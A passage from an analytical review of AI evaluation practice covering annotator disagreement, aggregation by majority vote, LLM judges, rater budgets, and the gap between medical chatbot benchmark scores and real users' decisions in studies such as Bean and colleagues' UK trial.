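The advantage shrinks for smaller groups. On the DICES conversations, the model Amin and colleagues examined made larger errors as they defined groups more narrowly, and generally did worse for less common racial groups. People were also better than most models at judging which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse. In its reasoning, the model seemed to shift from estimating opinion to applying a definition of toxicity.

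These results answer only part of the objection. Developers who ask a judge "Is this comment toxic?" get a single verdict, which hides the minority opinion that a percentage would show. Asking the same model repeatedly didn't help much, because it gave nearly the same answer each time. Developers also still need opinions from real members of a group to check whether a model's estimates for that group are accurate.

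### Judging items on which people disagree

LLM judges sometimes appear to outperform people on the items that people dispute most. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined this apparent advantage using human ratings of code summaries, notes explaining code changes, and the readability of code.

On code summaries that all three raters had scored differently for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human score was 0.41 to 0.45 (alpha), while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. The model therefore seemed to match the human consensus better than individual raters did.

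But the way researchers select disputed items can produce this result. If they pick summaries because the raters disagreed, the raters' agreement will be low by design, while the judge's scores play no part in the selection. He and colleagues checked this by putting one human rating in the judge's place and selecting the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human "judge" had a lead of 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's lead on disputed items is therefore no evidence that it judges them better than a person does.

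Across all items, the best judge from each original study agreed with the human panel less than a typical panel member agreed with the rest, though for code readability the difference could be due to chance. The gap ranged from 0.58 against 0.84 for the content of Java summaries to 0.75 against 0.78 for how well a note explains the reason for a change. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which all now have successors, did not consistently do better. A judge with a low score disagrees with these raters but is not necessarily wrong. Computer science students rated the readability of the code, for example, and a strong model might notice problems that they missed.

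In this study, one person is a better guide to the panel's opinions than a model is, but in Amin and colleagues' study, the model is the better guide to the group's. The inequality above suggests a reason. All three raters gave about half of the Java summaries the same content score, and when opinions barely vary, any consistent error makes the model less accurate than one person. Opinions about toxic comments vary more, so one person's view is a poor guide to everyone else's. This explanation remains untested because the two studies also gave their models different tasks.

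He and colleagues recommend that people keep reviewing disputed items, where the inequality is most favourable to models. The two positions are compatible if the model estimates how many people would object to a comment and people decide whether those objections should count.

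## How many judgements become one label

Merging several annotators' labels into one is called aggregation. The usual method, majority vote, records which side won but not by how much. Suppose ten annotators say whether each of three comments is toxic:

| Comment | Toxic | Not toxic | Majority label | Judgements that match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Toxic | 10 |
| B | 7 | 3 | Toxic | 7 |
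| C | 4 | 6 | Not toxic | 6 |

A classifier that predicts all three majority labels has an accuracy of 100%. But it matches only 23 of the 30 individual judgements (77%), and no classifier that gives one label per comment could match more.

The outvoted raters may also include most of those who belong to the group a post is about. Suppose that group makes up 20% of a large pool of raters, and 70% of its members find the post harmful, compared with 30% of the other raters. The overall share who find it harmful is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, so the majority label is "safe".

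Munir and colleagues argue that majority vote is a primary site of demographic discrimination and typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. The arithmetic shows how this can happen, but the outcome depends on who is in the pool and how much the groups disagree. If half of the other annotators had found the post harmful, the overall share would have been 54% and the label would have been "harmful". People outside the group a post is about can also judge it more harshly than members do, as they did for posts about Black people and women in Suvarna and colleagues' data.

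### Scoring a classifier against each person

One alternative is to compare a classifier's answer with every annotator's label. That would be a little unfair, because some labels are slips that the annotator wouldn't repeat. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, devised a method that tries to remove the slips and keep the differences of opinion:

1. Define each annotator's primary label for a comment as the one they would give most often if they labelled it attentively many times, with no memory of their earlier answers.
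2. Estimate p_flip, the probability that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. Some annotators see the same comment twice. Their two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens with probability 2 × p_flip × (1 − p_flip). For comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, repeated answers differed 29% of the time, so p_flip was about 0.18.
3. Correct the split. With two possible labels, the corrected share is (observed share − p_flip) ÷ (1 − 2 × p_flip). A comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic becomes about 65% toxic and 35% not. Slips push a split towards 50–50, so removing them makes it more lopsided. If p_flip is larger than the minority's share, the method treats the whole minority as slips.
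4. Draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and score the classifier against all of them. For this comment, the answer "toxic" matches about 65% of the labels.

Many datasets contain no repeated questions. For these, Gordon and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a technique from film recommendation, to predict each annotator's labels from patterns across all the annotators. They treat labels that differ from the predictions as slips. This can misclassify a consistent but unusual opinion as an error, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to protect dissenters.

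Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had collected, each labelled by four to ten annotators. The best published classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on the majority labels. A hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label would score 1.0 on the usual test but only 0.73 on the adjusted one. Its recall fell to 0.49 because about half of all "toxic" judgements concerned comments that the majority considered harmless. A real classifier built for the test dropped from 0.97 to 0.73, almost the same as the hypothetical one. Predicting the majority label more accurately would therefore barely raise the adjusted score.

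The next table gives the accuracy of the same kind of perfect classifier on four other tasks. On the usual test, it would score 100% on each.

| Task | Against every label | After removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the credibility of a news article | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating how adult a web page is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 98.7% | 99.7% |

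The fall for photographs is nine points, which is much smaller than the fall for credibility but more than one might expect for pictures of cats and cars. The credibility figure comes from only 50 articles.

The 0.73 is also less exact than it looks. The film-recommendation technique gave 0.81 on the same comments. When Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, it removed only about a third of the distortion that slips had caused in the AUC, so a better correction would probably give a higher score.

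An AUC above 0.73 is also possible, although Gordon and colleagues present that figure as the maximum. Their perfect classifier answers only yes or no, and one that ranked comments by the share of people who object would score higher. Their approach is still reasonable, because a moderator must eventually remove each comment or leave it up. These doubts affect the size of the correction for toxicity but hardly weaken the contrast between judging toxicity and choosing the meaning of a word.

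### Slips, unclear rules and differences of opinion

Researchers can repeat a question to check whether an annotator holds a steady view, but repetition doesn't reveal whether the annotator understood the task. To assess that, they need to know something about how the annotator reached the label.

HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the workers disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In the test set, workers split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the disputed posts, with nobody choosing "normal". This share would have been a third at most if workers had confused every pair of labels equally often, so the disagreement was moderately concentrated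 between these two labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues used the highlighting to test whether the disagreement was mere error. Someone who misread a post should highlight different words from someone who read it properly. They measured the overlap between two workers by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number either highlighted. Among pairs who gave different labels to these posts, 58% had an overlap above 0.5, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference that could easily be chance.

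This is good evidence that most of the workers noticed the same words, but it doesn't rule out other mistakes. If a post contains one slur, even a hurried worker will probably highlight it, but may then pick a label carelessly or misunderstand what counts as hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post are too few to separate real differences from noise. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines produced far higher agreement than a request for personal opinions, so a clearer rule might settle many of these disputes too.

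Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three classifiers, one on the majority labels, one on the proportions of workers who chose each label, and one on each worker's labels separately. All three matched the majority label on at least 80% of the unanimous posts but only 55–58% of the disputed ones. The researchers conclude that the remedy is to change how the labelling is designed rather than how the model is trained. That goes too far, because they scored every classifier against the majority label, which gave no credit for predicting the dissenters' labels.

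The classifier trained on individual workers' labels had one advantage. When it was wrong about a post on the border between hate and offence, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the classifier trained on majority labels. A moderator could use that lower confidence to choose posts for review.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to infer the rules that annotators follow from their labels alone. Annotators therefore don't have to explain their decisions, and such explanations are often unreliable. The method first lists features of a conversation that might matter, such as the chatbot changing the subject, and a language model marks which of them each conversation contains. A simple program then looks for combinations of features that predict one annotator's "unsafe" labels. The resulting rule might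 be "unsafe if the user states a falsehood and the chatbot changes the subject".

To check the method, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to label text while treating either weapons or drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly reflected the difference. They then applied it to the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES and compared the raters' rules with rules inferred from safety experts' labels. The disagreements had several sources:

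- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot had replied safely. They had misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions would help.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The safety policy didn't say clearly whether this was acceptable, so its writers needed to decide.
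- In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Better instructions might not make them agree.

A majority vote would treat all of these as the same kind of disagreement. Benchmark makers can at least use the method to decide where to look, but they need to check its findings by hand, because with only 350 conversations and many possible combinations, some rules will fit by chance. The analysis also includes the 19 raters whom the DICES team had dropped for poor work, so misunderstandings may be rarer among the rest.

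### Choosing whose votes count

Where people do hold different opinions, a benchmark maker or platform has to choose whose opinions to follow. With majority vote, that choice depends on who happened to be in the annotator pool. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make the choice openly.

The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The person in charge then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four ethnic groups. The system picks annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median verdict, so a few unusual jurors can't decide the outcome. A forum could also vary the jury by subject, for example reserving more seats for women when a comment is about women.

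Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same answer. A version that was given only the groups an annotator belonged to was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, in line with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics add little once a model has information about a person's habits. The standard classifier was also much worse at predicting Black annotators' ratings (1.12) than Asian annotators' (0.83), while the new system did about equally well for both (0.65 and 0.62).

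The researchers asked moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white members. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. Two annotators picked at random disagreed more often about the comments whose verdict changed (46% of the time) than about the rest (37%).

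The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of jury composition, because the comparison changed both the model and the jury. Even for juries drawn from the original pool, the new system predicted average ratings better than the standard classifier, so the two would sometimes disagree regardless of who sat on the jury. A fairer test would run the same system with the moderators' juries and with juries that matched the original dataset. The study also can't show that the new decisions were better, because nobody asked members of a real community to judge them.

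An organisation could also use a jury to get the answer it wants. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exclude a relevant group, or use the jury to avoid blame for a decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would at least let critics object to specific choices about who is included.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) presents a model that removes the need to pick a jury by hand. One part of the model identifies the group that a post might harm, and another predicts how members of that group would rate it. The model predicted those members' average ratings with 22% less error than a model given no information about the annotators. This approach gives priority to the judgements of the people targeted, on the grounds that they bear the harm and have the most relevant experience.

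Predicting people's ratings usually means collecting personal information about them. Fleisig and colleagues found that asking annotators about their experiences and opinions of online content reduced the prediction error from 0.88 to 0.79, as much as asking about demographics did. Asking both kinds of questions reduced it further, to 0.69. A project could therefore improve its predictions without asking about religion or sexual orientation.

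### More items or more raters

All these methods need several labels per item, and labels cost money. With a budget for 1,000 labels, a benchmark maker could pay five people to rate each of 200 comments, or 50 people to rate each of 20. More comments cover more kinds of abuse, but more raters per comment make the final label depend less on which raters were picked. For the post that 38% of the pool found harmful, a random panel of five would reach a majority for "harmful" 28% of the time, a panel of 21 would do so 13% of the time, and a panel of 101 less than 1% of the time.

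*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to look for the smallest number of labels that could show that one model was better than another. When the score was based on average error, the best design used 50 or 100 raters per item in six of seven datasets, far more than the usual three to five.

Those simulations treated every label as a separate opinion. In practice, the same person rates many items, and a strict rater is likely to be strict about all of them. If 40 people each rate 25 conversations, the resulting 1,000 labels reflect the standards of only 40 people.

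In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to create an ideal model, made a worse copy by altering 30% of its responses at random, and checked how many labels it took to tell the two apart. They did this once ignoring who gave each rating and once tracking raters across items.

Tracking the raters increased the best number of labels per conversation in DICES from 40 to 100, on a score that compares the shares of people choosing each label. The total stayed at 1,000 labels, so the number of conversations fell from 25 to 10. In the toxicity data that Gordon, Patel and colleagues used, the best number of labels per item rose from 9 to 20 on the same score, and the total doubled from 500 to 1,000.

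Scores based on the majority label fared worse on DICES. When the researchers altered 20% of the responses, accuracy could distinguish the two models with 25,000 labels if the simulation left out raters' identities, but 50,000 labels weren't enough if it included them. A score based on shares needed 2,500. Majority voting discards information that could help distinguish the models, so evaluators who use it need more labels.

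These results don't mean that every safety test needs 100 raters per item. That number gave the clearest result at the smallest budget that worked, but it isn't a minimum, and above ten raters the simulation tried only multiples of 20. Real models also differ in less random ways than the artificial ones. Ten conversations can't cover the many ways a chatbot might give harmful advice, however many people rate them, so an evaluator who wants to know which subjects cause trouble will need more conversations than this calculation suggests.

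Pandita and colleagues could study only three datasets, because few benchmark makers publish individual labels along with an anonymous identifier for each rater. Publishing both takes little extra work once a project has collected the labels, although it can make raters easier to identify if the dataset also includes their demographics.

### Labels can change while rankings don't

Many labels can change without changing how systems rank. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used comparisons between answers from six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. It examined the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, and on 9.2% the two groups preferred opposite answers. The six models still ranked in the same order under both groups' verdicts.

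Part of that 23.6% would probably have appeared between two pairs of crowdworkers too, since even the two experts disagreed on half of all the comparisons in the collection. Most of the differences cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a model's share of wins by about two percentage points, enough to swap two models that are nearly level. Jha estimates that the chance of at least one model changing place is 28% with six models and 86% with ten evenly spaced over the same range.

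Most of those swaps would be between models of similar quality, so a buyer would lose little by choosing the wrong one. The individual labels matter more to a developer who trains a model on them or uses them to check an LLM judge.

Merging labels can make an LLM judge look more reliable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models generally agreed more with the majority verdict of three human coders than with the individual coders. Voting removes some mistakes, but it can also discard a defensible minority reading, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that the models are more accurate.

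*AltRA-Test* (2026) is a procedure for deciding whether an LLM judge can stand in for human annotators. In simulations with a large and a small group of annotators, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. The paper recommends variants of the test for researchers who want a judge to represent each group.

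### One decision, many opinions

A practical objection is that a platform must still either keep or remove a post, even when annotators disagree about it. Mitchell Gordon, who led the work on both disagreement-adjusted scores and juries, accepts this in Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021). He asks whether there is a better way to think about whom the decision makes unhappy.

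If leaving up a harmful post is as bad as removing a harmless one, and everyone's opinion counts the same, majority vote gives the decision that the fewest people will object to. But a platform may think that the first mistake is twice as bad as the second. If a share s of people find the post harmful, the expected loss is 2s for leaving it up and 1 − s for removing it, so removal is better whenever s is above one third. By that standard, the post that 38% of raters found harmful should come down, even though its majority label is "safe". A platform can make this calculation only if the dataset includes the share as well as the majority label.

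A forum can also follow the majority on every comment but score its filter against individual judgements. Reporting that the filter agrees with 77% of those judgements would prepare moderators for complaints better than reporting that it agrees with 100% of the majority labels.

Majority vote works well for tasks on which attentive, well-informed people would agree, such as deciding whether "java" means coffee or a programming language. If each of five annotators is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. Similarly, in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, language models' votes matched the human consensus well for clearly defined categories of election-related posts, but less well for satire.

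Voting is also fairly well suited to checking whether an AI system's answer is faithful to its source documents. For part of the data in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two annotators labelled each sentence, two more joined if those two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then removed several annotators whom a statistical model had identified as poor performers. Adding annotators only when the first ones disagree spends money on the doubtful cases, where it is most useful.

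Even on factual questions, voting fails when most people make the same mistake. If each of five annotators has only a 40% chance of getting a tricky item right, the majority has a 32% chance of being right, and asking more people lowers that chance further. Such items need an expert or a better rule.

A benchmark maker who isn't sure whether annotators' disagreement is noise or a real difference of opinion can ask some of them to label the same items twice, a few weeks apart. If people often change their answers, much of the disagreement is noise, and majority voting will remove much of it. In the data on adult web pages, annotators departed from their own primary label only about 5% of the time, yet the majority label matched only about 80% of individual opinions. A benchmark for that task should publish how many people chose each rating.

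## From a correct answer to a person's decision

Doctors can usually agree on the answer to a medical exam question, so a medical benchmark can have sound labels. But the benchmark scores only what the system writes, and a patient's health depends on what the patient does after reading it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between the two in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK.

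### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The participant has to choose a health service on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance and name the medical conditions behind that choice.

Three doctors wrote ten such scenarios and revised each one until they all agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on their combined list. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

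Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. Participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios to the models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

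The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of its answers included one. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right service. Overall, 43% of these choices were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

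The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% may overstate how much the conversations reduced accuracy. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed several when tested alone would have had more chances to name a correct one. The drop was about 13 points for the choice of service, which probably matters more to a patient's safety. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because people in all four groups answered the same questions, and it still shows no benefit from the chatbots.

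### Where the correct answers got lost

A chatbot could help only if a relevant condition came up in the conversation and the participant then adopted it. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario and when it was talking to a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, full scenario (%) | Relevant condition, in conversation (%) | Right service, full scenario (%) |
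|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Command R+ did worst with the full scenario and best in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points, so its move from worst to best could be due to chance.

The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

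Other evidence suggests that laypeople find it hard to judge medical answers. In the small study *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had rated them more complete and accurate.

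Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. For example, one participant with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In another two, they focused on an unimportant term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people who described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, telling one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had said that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain part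 of the difference.

Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made it harder for the chatbot to help. One held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. But a few conversations started badly and then improved. In one about kidney pain, the participant steered Llama 3 away from its initial misreading and reached the right answer.

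### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers can't recruit a thousand people every time they update a model, so a cheaper test that predicted these results would be useful. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests.

The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' results on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct.

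Some of the missing correlation is probably noise. There were only six exam questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, and each user score was based on about 60 answers. The comparison was also between medical topics. A hospital choosing a chatbot would instead want to know whether the model with the best exam score helps patients most, and three models are too few to answer that.

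In the other test, GPT-4o replaced the participants. It played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right service in 57.3%. They therefore reproduced more than half of the drop in naming conditions, but did much better than real people.

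The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When they did ten points better on one scenario than on another, people did only two or three points better at choosing the service. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores were unrelated to people's. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right service or none did.

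Research on customer service suggests what such simulations miss. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information upfront and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes. The Oxford participants often did the opposite, so a more realistic simulated patient would have to forget things and ask the wrong questions.

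### Dividing up the 61 points

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from the same experiment to estimate how much each difference between the benchmark and the user study contributed to the gap. They express it as a sum:

accuracy on the benchmark − accuracy in use = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

Each Γ (gamma) is the accuracy lost when the evaluator drops one assumption. Raman and colleagues started with the models' score on the doctors' scenarios and dropped three assumptions in turn.

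| What the evaluator scores | Correct (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95 | – |
| Its answer to one message in a participant's own words | 83 | 12 |
| Its suggestions in a conversation with the participant | 64 | 19 |
| The participant's final answer | 34 | 30 |

Raman and colleagues classify the first two assumptions, that patients write like doctors and that they send a single message, as task assumptions. An evaluator can test these by comparing the benchmark's inputs and replies with real conversations. The third, that the patient will adopt the model's answer, is an outcome assumption, which an evaluator can test only by observing what people do. On these figures, a benchmark with realistic conversations would close about half the gap. Raman and colleagues want benchmark makers to list such assumptions on a "BenchmarkCard" and evaluators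 to test them in stages.

How much of the drop in score is attributed to each assumption depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a model given a doctor's full description would score 90% in a conversation, a figure that nobody measured. An evaluator who introduced the conversation first would attribute 5 points of the drop to it and 26 to the switch to patients' own words. The total is still 31 points, but more of it is now attributed to the patients' wording and less to the conversation. The order can matter because the problems interact. A conversation may do little harm when the model already has all the facts.

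The equal split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on which the evaluator tests first. Suppose the evaluator began with the patient's decision, by showing people the model's answer to the doctor's full description, and 75% of them answered correctly. The decision would account for 20 points and the task assumptions for 41. Raman and colleagues describe their decomposition as approximate and meant for ranking assumptions, which seems the right use for it.

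The 64% is also lower than all three models' conversation scores in the original study, which ranged from 65.7% to 73.2% and averaged 68.6%. Raman and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their figure. The original study counted a condition if the chatbot mentioned it at any point, so a stricter rule, such as counting only its last reply, could explain the difference. If 68.6% is used instead of 64%, the task assumptions account for about 26 points of the drop and the user's decision accounts for about 35.

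*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that no benchmark can observe the last step, because it depends on whether patients follow what the model tells them. That is true of the decision itself, but some of the 30 points may come from how the chatbots presented their answers. The chatbots often gave participants several possibilities, most of them wrong. A scorer could read the transcript and penalise a reply that didn't make clear which possibility was most dangerous.

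### Participants were acting

The 34% that Raman and colleagues call "deployment" performance comes from a controlled user study. Participants received £2.25 and read about symptoms they didn't have. Someone in real pain could describe it from experience and would have more reason to keep asking questions, but might also be too frightened or ill to read a long reply. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

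It also recorded what people said they would do, a weakness it shares with other research on using chatbots to assess symptoms. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that surveys and experiments on the subject have relied largely on people's intentions, not on whether they followed the advice or sought care.

All three models date from 2024, and the control group used the internet as it was that year. Search engines made limited use of AI summaries at the time, and many participants who searched ended up on the National Health Service's website. A control group today would get some of its answers from a language model, so repeating the experiment would compare two ways of using AI.

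Bean and colleagues also accessed the models through their programming interfaces, while most people use an app. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that the same version of GPT may work with different instructions, tools and safeguards in ChatGPT, in ChatGPT Health and through the programming interface. A result from one of these may not hold for the others.

### Newer models and who asks the questions

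No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies have tested parts of the process, and several concern the 19-point loss that Raman and colleagues attribute to conversation. That loss seems odd at first, since a conversation lets the model ask for missing information, as a doctor would. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

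*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the newer studies, used real symptoms. In it, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their health problems to a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. In the other four, the system asked for more information before giving its final list of possible diagnoses. These four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version.

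Breda and colleagues checked the lists against diagnoses that some participants had received from a health professional. The system's top five included the professional's diagnosis in about 78% of cases. It also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions.

This is good evidence that part of the loss comes from who leads the conversation, and that developers can reduce it. But the study scored the system's list, not what users concluded from it, so it provides no evidence about the last 30 points. The accuracy figure also includes only people who received and reported a diagnosis, which may leave out those who stayed at home when they should have seen a doctor. Breda and colleagues attribute the earlier drop from about 95% to 34% largely to what laypeople left out or got wrong. That explanation is incomplete, since the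 chatbots in that experiment mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of users' final answers included one.

Models from 2026 still don't reliably ask questions before answering. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues wrote four scripts in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals the danger later. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient later reveals that they have diabetes, have skipped insulin and are breathing strangely, which suggests a life-threatening complication. In July 2026, the researchers ran the scripts with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

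In 9 of 12 runs, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medicines in its first reply. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, the models stopped giving early advice in all 12 runs, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines.

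The patients in these runs were scripted, and no run was repeated. Hua and colleagues also accept that some early advice is reasonable. Without the instruction, the models still corrected the patient in eight of nine cases where the patient stated a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off.

A larger test suggests that a simple instruction often isn't enough. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) scored 11 models on what they told a patient to do at each point in a conversation. Brief instructions improved ten of them. But when the right step was to ask for more information, models given these instructions asked only 33.5% of the time and often recommended care too soon.

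Other people's comments can also change the advice a patient gets. In an evaluation of ChatGPT Health that Hua and colleagues summarise, the service's advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In more than half of the emergencies, it told patients to get checked within a day or two when they should have gone to an emergency department.

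*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, reports the most favourable result for human users. Students with access to a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably know which findings to tell a model and can judge its reply. The diseases may also matter, because a search engine helps less with a rare disease than with the common conditions in the Oxford scenarios.

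### What simulated cases can settle

Researchers found a gap between exams and medical practice before they tested chatbots with the public. In 2024, Hager and colleagues compared models' results on licensing exams with their diagnoses for cases from MIMIC-IV, a collection of real hospital records. Raman and colleagues report that performance was up to 15% lower on the hospital cases. Exam questions give all the facts at once, but doctors learn about a hospital patient gradually and may lack some of the facts.

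Systems have since become much better at working through such cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents ask for information, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

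The emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, another collection of hospital records, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article also reports that much of the improvement in diagnosis came from better underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. The physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would usually send the complex cases to specialists.

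Simulated cases like these can show whether a system asks for the right information and can interpret the reply. They also let researchers give doctors and machines the same case, which is almost impossible with real patients. A system that failed this test would be unlikely to do better with a patient who forgets to mention a medicine. MAI-DxO succeeded, beating generalists by a large margin, so there is one less reason to expect it to fail in a clinic.

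But the benchmark assumes that the answer to each question is available. A written case can supply where the pain is when the system asks, while a patient may not understand the question or answer a different one. The simulation also ends with the system's diagnosis, so it can't show whether a patient or doctor would accept that diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. EconoTimes reports that the company gave no start date.

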